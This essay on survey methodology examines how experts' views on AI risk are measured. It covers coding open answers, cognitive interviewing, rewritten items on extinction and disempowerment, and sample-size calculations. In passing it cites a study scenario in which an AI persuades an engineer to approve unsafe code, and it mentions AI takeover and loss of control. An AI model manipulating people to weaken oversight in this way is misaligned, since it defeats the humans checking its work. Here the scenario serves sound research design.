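| | Probability of extinction | Greatest worry | Median probability | Share naming extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
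| First group | All 100 answer 5% | All 100 name disinformation | 5% | 0% |
| Second group | 3 answer 90%, 97 answer 0% | 3 name extinction, 97 name jobs | 0% | 3% |

Experts' worries also differ from their estimates of harm when they can name more than one risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Delphi study of 272 experts, each participant picked the three risks that concerned them most out of 24. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked 8th by concern but 20th by severity, possibly because experts rated severity only in their own areas but chose their top concerns from all 24 risks.

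The 3% and the 5% are still somewhat in tension. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths, which is more than anyone expects from deepfakes. A researcher who believed the 5% and worried in proportion to expected deaths would name extinction. So either few researchers worry in that way, or many of them don't hold the number very firmly. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* argues for the second explanation, that most machine-learning researchers will give a number when asked but have no settled belief that it represents. The two surveys had different respondents, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

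### How answers become percentages

O'Donovan and colleagues first tried software that groups texts by topic, but it was unhelpful. One researcher then read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 codes, or categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 codes and gave each answer up to three.

The published shares add up to about 137%, so the average answer received roughly 1.4 codes. Many respondents evidently named several worries although the question asked for one. One wrote that AI belongs to people who care only about money and power, seldom serves the public, pursues the wrong goals, and will probably become riskier as it becomes more intelligent. Open questions can still produce double-barreled answers, but readers can see when an answer contains more than one worry.

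Five of the codes could contain fears of a catastrophe caused by advanced AI.

| Code | Share of answers | An answer that received it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing it is "aligned with our interests" |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | "I think the most interesting one is AGI." |
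| Safety | 1.6% | "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety." |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | "Eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI becomes more capable |

The AI Impacts outcome combines extinction and disempowerment, which are separate codes here. Together they cover between 3.4% and 4.4% of answers, depending on how many answers received both. Adding alignment and control changes the range to 4.0% to 8.4%. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, points out that existential risk didn't make the top ten. That is true of the single code, but a category combining all of these codes could rank as high as fourth, just behind misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues do combine four codes about how people use AI, and report that nearly a quarter of answers mention at least one of them. The ranking depends on how the coder groups answers,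 much as a forecast depends on how a question divides the possibilities.

Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement and that more people worried about control or alignment than about existential risk. Some of the categories are hard to tell apart. An answer about a tool that could be "misused in the wrong hands" went under misuse, which the team defined as incorrect or inappropriate use, though "wrong hands" suggests malice. A fear that terrorists will end civilisation with an engineered virus could fit under malicious use, existential risk or both.

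A second coder would show how much this matters, but O'Donovan and colleagues report no measure of agreement. Simple agreement would be a poor measure for a rare code. Suppose two coders each assign "existential risk" to 3% of answers and never to the same one. They still agree about 94% of the answers, because they both leave the code off nearly all of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

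Chance alone would produce 94.2% agreement here, so kappa is slightly below zero.

Open questions also miss worries that people have but don't think of when asked. In 1987 Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott reported an experiment that asked about the most important problem facing the United States. Only about 2% of people who answered in their own words named one of four unusual problems, such as the quality of public schools. When another group saw those four on a list, with the option of naming something else, 60% chose one of them. The London survey may show a milder version of this. Use of data without consent was among the three harms that researchers ticked most often, but only 4.0% of the open answers concerned privacy and 1.1% concerned training data. Part of that gap is expected, since people could tick several harms and the open question asked for one.

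### What an interviewer can add

An interviewer could have asked the person who wrote "I think the most interesting one is AGI" what they meant, but nobody can ask them now. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations. Twenty of them identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

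The London team's list has no code for the risk from automated AI research. The closest is probably "speed", with 1.6% of answers. Opinion may have shifted in the year between the two studies, but the differences in method could explain the gap on their own. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, partly by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement" and partly through personal contacts. They spent much of each interview on automated AI research, then asked what risks it might create and how worrying these were compared with other AI risks. The result shows that most people in a group chosen for its knowledge of the subject take the risk very seriously, but not how many of them would have raised it unprompted.

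"Severe and urgent" also combines two judgments, and the phrase comes from the analysis. The interviewers asked how worried people were, and someone can be very worried about a danger that is severe but distant.

Field and colleagues' counts vary with how they classify the answers. In their abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected the most capable research systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use. In the main results, half of the 20 who took a clear position expected companies to keep such models internal, and others gave mixed answers. Field alone developed the theme codes, and the language model Claude sorted participants into the categories shown in the charts, so this study also lacks a measure of agreement between human coders.

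The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave. In 18 of them, participants said automated research would make other dangers worse. "It just speeds up other threat models," one said. This would be a problem for a survey that asked experts to divide 100% among automated research, cyberattacks and engineered viruses, because automated research could cause the other two.

Another participant said of "red lines", the limits meant to trigger a response from governments or companies, that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk itself. Severity thresholds have the same problem. Ten million deaths is a clear limit, but many people who fear losing control of AI aren't thinking of a death toll.

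### Cognitive interviewing, step by step

Researchers can also use interviews to test a questionnaire before sending it out. In a cognitive interview, the interviewer mainly wants to find out how a person understood an item and arrived at an answer, and is less interested in the opinion itself.

1. The designers recruit a few people from the group they plan to survey. For AI researchers, they should include some who dislike such surveys, because a critic like Thomas Dietterich will notice presuppositions that others accept without thinking.
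2. The participant practises thinking aloud. A common exercise is to count the windows in one's home while describing what one pictures.
3. The participant answers the draft item and says whatever comes to mind. The interviewer says little except "keep talking".
4. The interviewer asks follow-up questions, known as probes. As QRCA Views (2026), a magazine for qualitative researchers, explains, scripted probes target words that the designers already suspect, while a pause or a puzzled look prompts a spontaneous one. Probing straight after an item catches thoughts while they are fresh. Waiting until the end of the questionnaire avoids influencing later answers, but people forget.
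5. The designers compare notes on each item across all the interviews and decide which problems need fixing.
6. They revise the wording and try it on new people, since the first group now knows what the item is supposed to mean. They repeat this until the interviews stop turning up serious problems.

Willis's short-course guide (1999) and his *Cognitive interviewing* (2005) both cover thinking aloud and probing as the main techniques. Beatty and Willis (2007) reviewed the method and described one tradition in which the interviewer mostly listens and another in which the interviewer actively probes. Listening interferes less, but some people find it hard to talk while they think. Probing gets to the suspect words quickly, but it can make people doubt a word they had understood.

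A round usually has 5 to 15 interviews. If a fault affects a share *p* of respondents, and the interviewer always notices it, the chance of finding it at least once in *n* interviews is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of respondents affected | 5 interviews | 10 interviews | 15 interviews | 30 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 76% | 94% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 79% | 96% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 54% | 79% |

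Five interviews will probably miss a fault that affects one in ten respondents, or nearly 280 people in a survey the size of AI Impacts'. If interviewers notice the fault only half the time, their chance of finding it is the same as for a fault that affects one in twenty respondents and is always noticed.

Blair, Conrad and colleagues (2006) also argue that each additional interview is another chance to find any undiscovered problem. Blair and Conrad (2011) simulated samples of different sizes and found that larger ones regularly revealed serious problems that small ones had missed. Testing in several small rounds is still sensible, because there is little point in interviewing 30 people about a question whose fault was obvious after three.

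### A probe script for "severe disempowerment"

The AI Impacts question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" would be a good candidate for such a test. The participant first answers it while thinking aloud. The interviewer then uses these probes in order.

| Probe | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| How did you arrive at that number? | Whether disempowerment played any part in the answer |
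| Could you put the question in your own words? | Which parts the participant dropped or changed |
| What did "severe disempowerment" mean to you here? | The participant's own definition |
| What did you take "similarly" to mean? | Whether the outcome has to be as permanent as extinction, as bad, or both |
| Can you describe an outcome that would only just count, and one that would only just fall short? | The severity threshold |
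| People live comfortably, but machines make every important decision and nobody can change that. Does it count? | Whether loss of control is enough without suffering |
| A dictator uses obedient AI to rule the world permanently. Does that count? | Whether "the human species" can lose its power to a human being |
| How much of your number was for extinction, and how much for everything else? | The split that the survey can't recover |
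| Would you change your number now? | Whether the discussion altered the answer |

The general probes have to come first, because once the interviewer has mentioned a dictator, it is too late to find out whether the participant would have thought of one unprompted. A spontaneous probe might be "You stopped at 'permanent'. What were you thinking about?"

If four out of ten participants count the comfortable world as fitting the phrase and six don't, the phrase needs a definition. The right definition depends on the purpose of the survey, so the interviews won't show which one to use. It also wouldn't be safe to report that 40% of AI researchers read the phrase this way, because ten volunteers are far too few for an estimate.

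### Does testing improve questions?

In 1994 Stanley Presser and Johnny Blair compared four ways of testing the same questionnaire, using each more than once. Panels of survey experts found the most problems, and did so cheaply. Behaviour coding, in which observers note every time a respondent asks for clarification or an interviewer departs from the script, was the most consistent from one trial to the next. Cognitive interviews were less consistent, but they and the expert panels were better at finding questions whose answers would be hard to interpret.

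In 2009, Frederick Conrad and Blair found that interviewers and independent judges often disagreed about whether a particular remark revealed a problem. Interviewers who probed whenever they saw fit reported more problems than those who followed up only on what participants had said, but the judges were less likely to agree with them. The judges still largely agreed on which questions most needed repair. This suggests that interviews are more reliable for finding the questions to fix first than for identifying exactly what is wrong with them.

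Fewer studies have checked whether the revised questions work better. Willis and Susan Schechter used cognitive interviews to predict how rewording five questions would change the answers, and in 1997 they reported that field experiments had supported the prediction for four of them. A later experiment by Barbara Forsyth and colleagues found that the questions testers had flagged did cause more problems in the field, but it found less evidence that revising them helped. Testing seems to be better at finding faults than at fixing them, so revised questions need to be tested again.

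### What AI surveys disclose about their testing

AI Impacts asked test respondents to take its survey while explaining aloud what they thought the questions meant. Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 interviews were with AI researchers and students and covered new questions. The general extinction question and the one about losing control were already in the 2022 survey, so the 2023 interviews may not have covered them. The paper's methods section doesn't give the number of interviews, and neither it nor the FAQ records what testers understood by "disempowerment". The paper does include one finding from testing, which suggested that people think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

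Some problems with the questions appeared only in the responses. When asked for a number of years, some respondents typed a date such as 2033, and others wrote "never" or "infinity". Grace and colleagues could correct these answers because the intention was clear, but they could not tell from an answer whether the respondent had misread "similarly permanent".

AI Impacts keeps old wordings so that it can compare results across years, but this can preserve mistakes. In its fixed-years questions, the last date is 40 years away for high-level machine intelligence and 50 for everything else only because of an accident in an earlier round. The 2023 survey repeated the mismatch for consistency. Giving one random group the old wording and another a corrected version would preserve the comparison while fixing the mistake.

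Before their 2021 survey of catastrophe scenarios, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett held about ten calls in which testers completed the draft and commented as they went. These calls produced much richer comments than asking for feedback by email. The most helpful testers were people the team also wanted as respondents, which was a real drawback with only 135 people on the invitation list.

The testers were better at finding flaws than at suggesting fixes. One wanted the scenarios to be mutually exclusive, so the team made a change, which the next tester wanted reversed. Respondents to the final survey then complained that the scenarios overlapped. Clarke later concluded that the survey had asked precise questions about ideas that were still vague, so people could interpret the same question differently without anyone noticing. He recommended more open questions, or interviews instead of a survey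 when the group is small. Open questions take longer to answer, though, and tired or annoyed respondents may skip them or quit the survey.

The fullest recent record of question testing comes from Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, who asked experts how likely AI systems are to talk people into decisions that weaken human control. In their first draft, they asked for an estimate of every factor in their risk model, but participants found this slow and had trouble reasoning in such detail. In the second, they asked for one overall judgement per scenario and listed the factors to consider. There were too many factors to hold in mind at once, and the answers didn't show which one had driven them. In the final version, they asked four questions per scenario, on realism, the effect of persuasion, how often such decisions arise, and the harm that would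 follow, and then had experts rank the scenarios.

The eight experts whose answers Levy and colleagues analysed made different assumptions, even though nobody complained about the level of detail in the final version. In one scenario, an AI persuades an engineer to approve unsafe code. One expert thought persuasion would raise the chance of a bad decision by less than 5 percentage points, partly because other AI models would catch the fault. Another put the increase above 30 points, but assumed the unsafe code had reached the engineer.

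These two answers might not conflict. If the code has a 10% chance of getting past the other checks, and persuasion then raises the chance of approval by 40 percentage points, persuasion raises the overall chance of approval by 4 points. Some experts may have included the chance of getting past the other checks, while others assumed the code had already done so. Levy and colleagues found this out because they had asked for written reasons. They recommend stating which safeguards are in place, asking for estimates under different assumptions, and letting experts discuss their assumptions.

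One participant also ranked the scenarios in reverse order by mistake, which the team confirmed by asking. Such checks are easy with a small group, but in an anonymous survey of thousands, a reversed ranking looks like an unusual opinion.

### Language models as question testers

A language model can review a questionnaire in seconds. In *ChatGPTest* (2024), Francisco Olivos and Minhui Liu tried GPT models on two questionnaires. They suggest adding a model review before testing with people, which could reduce the number of rounds, and letting the researchers decide which comments to accept. This review is closer to an expert panel than to a cognitive interview, because it checks the wording for faults but doesn't show how a member of the target group understood it.

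There is little evidence on how well a model's review of a questionnaire matches human testing, and a simple count of the problems found would be misleading. Suppose interviews reveal 15 faults in a questionnaire, and a model flags 60, including 12 of those 15. The model has found 80% of the faults revealed by the interviews, but only 20% of the faults it flagged match one of them. The other 48 may be false alarms, or faults that a small round of interviews missed. A split-ballot experiment on some of them would help to tell which.

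Using models as simulated respondents is riskier. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts extinction question to 241 models from 33 developers. The study collected the models' own estimates and did not test the question itself, but it suggests a difficulty. Almost all the models named loss of control as the most likely cause. AI researchers who answer the same question may have wars, dictators, terrorists or nothing definite in mind, and cognitive interviews are meant to reveal that variety. An ambiguous question will look clear if nearly all the simulated respondents think of the same cause.

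## Rewriting the items and testing the rewrites

Once designers know what is wrong with a question, they need rules for rewriting it and an experiment to test whether the new version works better. Four of the items above are worth rewriting in full: the statement about nuclear war, the question about extinction or disempowerment, the three scenarios for 2030, and the statement that AGI is too far away to worry about.

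### Six rules and a clarity test

1. Make one claim per item, unless a decision depends on the combined outcome.
2. State the date, the cause and the severity.
3. Let the answer options name the quantity itself, in numbers where possible.
4. Describe what AI does in terms that people on both sides of the debate accept.
5. Ask how likely a condition is before asking anyone to assume it.
6. Give respondents a way to reject the question.

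Besides agreement scales, the third rule excludes scales from "very unlikely" to "very likely", which avoid acquiescence but leave each expert to decide what the steps mean. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), M. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University warned against expressing uncertainty only in words. *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk partly based on that paper, gives an example. When senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on the word "likely", the lowest probability they would accept for it varied by a factor of about 10,000.

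The sixth rule comes partly from complaints by experts. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, which covered two flame retardants, experts wanted an "I don't know" box and didn't have one. In a similar exercise on plastic softeners, *Policy relevant results from an expert elicitation on the health risks*, experts found the questions hard to interpret and had no way to explain their answers. Not knowing the answer is different from thinking the question makes no sense, so each needs its own box. However, Krosnick and colleagues reported in 2002 that "no opinion" options attract people who want to avoid the effort of answering.

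Decision analysts use the clarity test to check whether an item is precise enough. An item passes if someone who knew everything that will ever happen could answer it without asking what was meant. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reprints a question from an October 2005 survey that asked public health experts how likely the bird flu virus H5N1 was to become an efficient human-to-human transmitter within three years. The question defined this as being able to spread through at least two generations of human cases. Without that definition, even a clairvoyant would have to ask how efficient the virus had to be.

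The severity scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* fails the test in one place. Severe financial losses end at $10 billion and catastrophic ones begin at $100 billion, so a clairvoyant who foresaw a $50 billion loss couldn't classify it. The team introduced the gap when it raised the threshold for "catastrophic" after think-aloud tests, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.

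An item can pass the clarity test and still confuse people. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting specialists and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. The question defined this precisely, in terms of computing power and better algorithms, but some of the respondents' written reasons suggested that they had interpreted it in different ways.

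The same pilot shows why it helps to ask for a forecast both with and without a condition. Without one, the specialists' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. Much of the disagreement was therefore probably about whether AI would reach that level, although a sample of 18 people is too small to be sure.

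### Deaths in place of nuclear war

The original statement called it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A replacement could read:

> Count an event if it would not have happened, or would have killed fewer than half as many people, without an AI system. It makes no difference whether someone used the system to do harm, made a mistake with it or lost control of it. Treat a war or an epidemic as one event.
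>
> What is the probability that, between now and 31 December 2050, at least one such event kills
>
> - 10,000 people or more? ____ %
> - 1 million people or more? ____ %
> - 10 million people or more? ____ %
> - a tenth of all people alive, or more? ____ %
>
> You can use decimals, such as 0.01%.
>
> ☐ I understand the question but cannot give probabilities.
>
> ☐ The question is unclear or assumes something I reject. (Please explain.)

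Respondents no longer need to decide how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely something must be to count as plausible, or whether software makes decisions. The answers also show how each respondent's estimate changes with severity. The threshold of 10 million deaths by 2050 matches IST's, and a tenth of humanity matches the Forecasting Research Institute's, so the results are easier to compare with theirs. Because the original item covered the whole century, a random half of respondents should see 2100 as the date.

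This version leaves out harms other than death, such as a permanent dictatorship. The Delphi study instead put several kinds of harm on one scale. Its top level covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and intangible harms such as lasting authoritarian rule. The team acknowledges that these may not be equally bad. Asking about each harm separately seems better, though it takes longer.

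The definition of "cause" remains a weak point. Even someone who knew the whole future would have to judge what would have happened without AI, and that judgement will get harder as AI is used more widely.

The thresholds may also influence the answers. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, reports an experiment with about 180 people on training courses. They gave the probabilities that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million and more than 2 million Muslims in England and Wales. People who saw the higher number first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both questions. A survey should therefore show the death tolls in rising order to a random half of respondents and in falling order to the rest, and report any difference in their answers.

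Asking people to divide 100% among ranges doesn't avoid the problem. In another of O'Hagan's experiments, participants gave an average probability of 7.7% to China winning fewer than 60 medals at the next Summer Olympics. When the questionnaire split that range in two, the probabilities for the two parts added up to 10.4%. The sample was small, but the result agrees with the earlier findings on partition dependence.

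### Extinction, loss of control, and either

AI Impacts asks for one probability covering both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A government may well need that total, so the rewrite keeps it and adds a separate probability for each outcome.

> Event A: No human being is alive on 31 December 2100, and humanity would not have died out by then without AI.
>
> Event B: Some human beings are alive on 31 December 2100, but AI systems make the main decisions of governments, armies and large companies. No person or group can overrule these systems, then or at any later time.
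>
> These events cannot both happen.
>
> 1. What is the probability that either A or B happens? ____ %
> 2. What is the probability of A? ____ %
> 3. What is the probability of B? ____ %
>
> (The same two boxes for people who cannot answer or who reject the question.)

The question about the total comes first because asking about each event separately tends to inflate the total. Giving a random half of respondents the questions in the opposite order could show by how much. The events are mutually exclusive, so a respondent's second and third answers should add up to the first.

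The medians for A and B need not add up to the median for the total, even if every respondent is consistent. Suppose one person gives 0% to A and 6% to B, another gives 6% to A and 0% to B, and a third gives 1% to each. The median is 1% for A and 1% for B, but 6% for the total. Means do add up, so a report that shows all three medians should also give the means and explain the discrepancy.

The new definition includes a comfortable world run by machines but excludes one that a dictator rules through obedient AI. Some people who answered the old question probably counted such a dictatorship, so the new total covers a somewhat different outcome. Researchers who also want to ask about dictatorship would need to add an Event C. The date also narrows the question, though perhaps not by much, judging by AI Impacts' 100-year version.

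"At any later time" passes the clarity test only if the clairvoyant can see to the end of history. "For at least 100 years" would be easier to imagine, but it would also count a loss of control that people eventually reverse. The choice depends on whether the survey is about permanent harm.

### A grid in place of three futures

Each of the Forecasting Research Institute's scenarios assumes the same speed of progress in software, science, driving and housework. A grid lets respondents choose a speed for each area separately.

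> For each task, what is the probability that an AI system able to do it exists by the end of each year shown? A system counts if it is as reliable as people who do the task for a living and costs no more than paying them. It does not have to be on sale. Your probabilities should not fall from left to right.

| Task | Exists already | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
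| Complete a freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five working days | ☐ | __% | __% | __% |
| Drive a car anywhere, and in any weather, that a competent driver could manage | ☐ | __% | __% | __% |
| Load and unload the dishwasher in an unfamiliar home as fast as most people | ☐ | __% | __% | __% |
| Plan and write up a laboratory study that a leading biology journal publishes, with people doing only the manual work | ☐ | __% | __% | __% |

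Below the grid, respondents would again see boxes for people who cannot answer or who reject the question, this time for each row.

Someone who expects AI to be excellent at programming but robots to be clumsy can now answer accurately. Respondents who think AI can already do part of what the question describes can tick the "exists already" box, and their answers show designers when to replace a row. Researchers can also compare the forecasts with what happened as the dates pass. The economists' survey already had one item in this style, about a household robot that can do at least four of five chores and succeeds more than 99% of the time.

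Filling in the grid takes more effort than giving three percentages, and the answers don't provide a combined probability. If a respondent gives each of the four capabilities a 50% chance by 2030, the chance of all four could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, so researchers who need that figure have to ask for it separately. The choice of tasks also affects the results, since a grid of mostly office tasks would make progress look faster than a grid of mostly robotics tasks.

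Conditional questions work better when they assume a single capability rather than a whole scenario. One random group could forecast deaths assuming that AI can run laboratory studies by 2030, and another assuming that it can do housework. The difference between their forecasts would help show which capability experts consider dangerous, though respondents may assume that one capability implies others. This happened in METR's pilot, where the specialists generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split.

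### How far away, and how much effort

"AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" contains a forecast, a priority and a reason for the priority. Each can have its own question.

> AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.
>
> 1. By the end of which year does the probability that AGI exists first reach 50%?
>
> Year: ____  ☐ It exists already  ☐ Never
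>
> 2. Out of every 100 AI researchers, how many should work mainly on reducing risks from AGI over the next two years? ____
>
> 3. What influenced your answer to question 2 most?
>
> ☐ When AGI may arrive  ☐ How harmful it may be  ☐ How much research can help  ☐ The importance of other work  ☐ Something else: ____
>
> (The same two boxes for each question.)

A researcher who expects harmless AGI next year and one who expects lethal AGI next year can now give the same date but very different answers to the second question. The respondent closest to the old "agree" gives a distant date, answers 0 to the second question, and names timing as the main influence. If opinion changes, readers can see whether forecasts or priorities changed.

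The rewrite drops "worry," which some people will want to keep because a researcher can be deeply worried about AGI and still think that more research wouldn't help. Respondents will also find it hard to judge the number of researchers without knowing how many work on these risks now, but telling them the current figure would anchor their answers. The clarity test doesn't help with the second question, because knowing the future doesn't settle what people ought to do.

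### What structured elicitation can contribute

Structured elicitation is a set of methods for drawing careful probability judgements from a small group of experts, usually when a decision can't wait for better data. Morgan argues that the topic must be one people have some ability to predict, and that in many subjects experts know a great deal but can't forecast. That ability becomes more doubtful as questions move from natural science towards human behaviour. This is a serious concern for surveys about AI's effect on civilisation, which depends heavily on human behaviour.

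Morgan also recommends asking for the best estimate last, because people adjust too little from the first number they think of. In an example from the talk, a colleague says the drive to the airport takes 45 minutes at most. When asked whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a missed flight after a 60-minute drive and raises the maximum to 65.

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, builds this kind of challenge into a workshop. As O'Hagan explains, around four to eight experts first agree on an unambiguous definition of the quantity. Each expert then privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, followed by a median and quartiles, which together divide the range into four equally likely parts. A trained facilitator reveals the answers and leads a discussion of the differences. The group then agrees on the probabilities that a rational, impartial observer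 would assign after listening to them.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) includes discussion but doesn't seek agreement. Experts answer alone, compare their reasons and answer again, and an analyst combines the second answers. In *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA (Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate)*, Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026) say each item usually asks for the lowest plausible value, the highest, the best estimate, and how confident the expert is that the truth lies between the lowest and highest. They suggest that experts practise on an unrelated question, such as tomorrow's temperature at noon, and that two independent specialists review the real questions.

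Roger Cooke's method, often called the Classical Model, weights experts by their performance on test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Suppose two experts each answer 20 test questions with ranges that they are 90% sure contain the right answer. If one expert's ranges contain it 18 times and the other's 11 times, the first gets much more weight, provided the ranges aren't too wide to be useful. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, cite an analysis of 322 experts in 63 studies in which such weights usually gave better results than a simple average. However, the test questions have to resemble the real ones, and nobody can write 20 questions with known answers that resemble questions about human extinction.

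A mass survey describes what researchers believe, so giving more weight to the better forecasters would defeat its purpose. Elicitation instead tries to get the best available judgement, and Morgan chooses experts to cover the range of responsible views, not to represent a population. Some parts of elicitation still suit a survey of thousands.

| Part of the method | In a mass survey |
|---|---|
| Agreeing on definitions | Use a small panel beforehand, then print the definition beside the answer box |
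| Practice question | Yes, one short question |
| Lowest and highest values before the best estimate | Only for one or two main items |
| Challenges from a facilitator | Only automatic prompts about inconsistent answers |
| Written reasons | One optional box after each main item |
| Test questions | A few, for analysis and not for weighting the main result |
| Discussion and second answers | No, but a separate panel of 5 to 12 people can do this |

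The definition needs to be on the same screen as the question because people skip instructions. O'Hagan describes a European food safety exercise in which experts received detailed guidance by email, and their answers showed that they had either not read it or not understood it.

Ranges are useful for making people think, but they aren't precise measurements. O'Hagan asked course participants for an upper limit on how long a taxi journey to Heathrow would take. Their average answer was about 90 minutes whether the question asked for a limit they were 95% confident about or one they were "almost sure" about. For one-off events such as extinction, Hanea and colleagues recommend using only the best estimate in the analysis. They call the idea that stating a range first improves that estimate sensible but insufficiently tested.

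### A split-ballot test of the old and new wordings

The first test should change one thing at a time. One random group would see the original nuclear-war statement. Another would see it with "that kills at least 10 million people" in place of the comparison with nuclear war, and with the same agree–disagree options. Respondents to the metasurvey said they would have agreed with something milder, and comparing these two groups would show how many people that applies to. A third group could see the original statement with "the use of AI systems" in place of "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems".

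Suppose the designers want to be able to detect a rise in agreement from 36% to 46%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). Those choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.36 × 0.64 + 0.46 × 0.54) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 375

A slightly stricter formula gives 379, so about 380 people per group is a sensible target. Two groups need 760 respondents, or about 5,100 invitations at AI Impacts' response rate of 15%. Detecting a rise of 5 points would take about 1,500 people per group, while 100 per group would be enough to detect a rise of 20 points.

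Comparing average probabilities also takes large samples, because the answers vary widely. With a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the extinction questions, detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 1,100 people per group. The researchers should write down the main comparison and the expected direction before they see any data, since with ten wordings they could easily find a difference by chance.

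The full rewrite needs another kind of test, because a percentage who agree and a median probability aren't on the same scale. After answering either version, respondents could all read the same few cases and say whether each would count under the question they answered. In one case, a terrorist group might use AI to design a virus that kills 20 million people. If only half of the people who saw the old wording say this counts, they were answering different questions, and if 95% of those who saw the new wording say it does, the new wording is clearer. Whether respondents understood the question the same way matters more here than whether the headline figure changed.

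Comparing the random halves that were given different dates is another test. If the groups are large, the average probability for 2100 should be at least as high as the average for 2050, and most researchers would probably expect it to be clearly higher. If the averages are about the same, respondents may have ignored the date.

### Checking that answers fit together

Software can check several things while a person is still answering:

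- Probabilities must not rise with the death toll or fall with a later date.
- If two events exclude each other, their probabilities must add up to the probability of either one.
- If a set of conditions covers every possibility, the forecast without conditions must lie within the range of the conditional forecasts.

The economists' survey applied the last check and others after people had answered. Its researchers invited experts with flagged answers to reconsider, then excluded any forecasts that still failed the last check. The medians hardly changed. For example, the economists' median growth forecast with rapid AI progress went from 3.5% to 3.3%, and their unconditional forecast stayed at 2.5%.

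For the growth question, the number of economists in the analysis fell only from 69 to 64. Members of the public couldn't revise their answers, and their number fell from 401 to 261. Economists may make fewer mistakes, but losing a third of a sample is a good reason to show the check immediately. The prompt could be "You gave a higher probability to 10 million deaths than to 1 million. Would you like to change either answer?" Respondents should be free to refuse, and the survey should store their first answers. Researchers could show the prompts to only half of the sample to test whether they change the results.

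Passing these checks doesn't make an answer sensible. Someone who types 50% for every death toll and every date will pass the first one.

### Keeping the trend

A survey can reword an item and keep its trend by giving one random group the old item, unchanged, and another the new one. Answers to the old item continue the existing series, answers to the new item start another, and the difference between them shows how much the rewording changes responses.

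With 380 people per group, the 95% margin of error on the difference between 36% and 46% is about 7 points either way. The difference is large enough to show that the wording matters, but the estimate is too imprecise to convert old figures into new ones. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 2,100 people per group. The difference may also change over time, for example if news about AI weapons makes people read "catastrophe" differently, so both versions should run in at least two rounds. Until then, it is safer to chart the two versions as separate lines than to join them.

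### What the rewrites cost

The four rewrites require up to 22 answers instead of six. Fewer people finish longer questionnaires, and those who do may answer less carefully. Hanea and colleagues pass on advice to ask roughly 20 questions in a full day of elicitation, far fewer than a 15-minute survey usually contains. The Delphi team decided against subdividing its 24 risks because the extra ratings would have been too much for a three-round study.

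Showing each respondent only one of the rewrites solves most of this. With four rewrites, a survey of 2,700 respondents would have 675 answers to each, and the margin of error for a share near one half would double from about 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points. Researchers could no longer study how one person's answers to different rewrites are related. The trade-off seems fair unless the survey is meant to study those relationships.

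Some respondents may understand a vivid scenario better than an abstract definition such as "No person or group can overrule these systems", but the scenario would also make the particular route it describes seem more likely. One compromise is to give all respondents the definition first, then show a short example to a random half of them. The example is worth keeping if it makes respondents agree more on which cases count without changing their probability estimates.

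The objection about precision is harder to answer. Standard methods assume that a set of probabilities can represent an expert's knowledge, but *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* points out that work in decision theory has shown this isn't always true. An AI researcher may have nothing more exact to say than "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Asking them for four probabilities may lead them to invent four numbers from that one vague feeling.

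But the old items have the same problem. AI Impacts' question also requires a number, and respondents to the nuclear-war statement express the same vague feeling as "weakly agree". The box for people who can't give probabilities at least makes the problem visible. If 40% of respondents tick it for extinction and 5% for driverless cars, the extinction figures deserve much less confidence, and researchers should say so prominently in their report. For events this remote, it may be better to ask fewer people for longer explanations.

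### Which proposals have evidence behind them

*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found a lack of empirical evidence for almost every choice of elicitation method. Hanea and colleagues know of no large experiment comparing SHELF, IDEA and Cooke's method. Some of the proposals here have more support than others.

| Proposal | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Item-specific options in place of agreement | Many experiments, mostly with the public; usually better or no worse |
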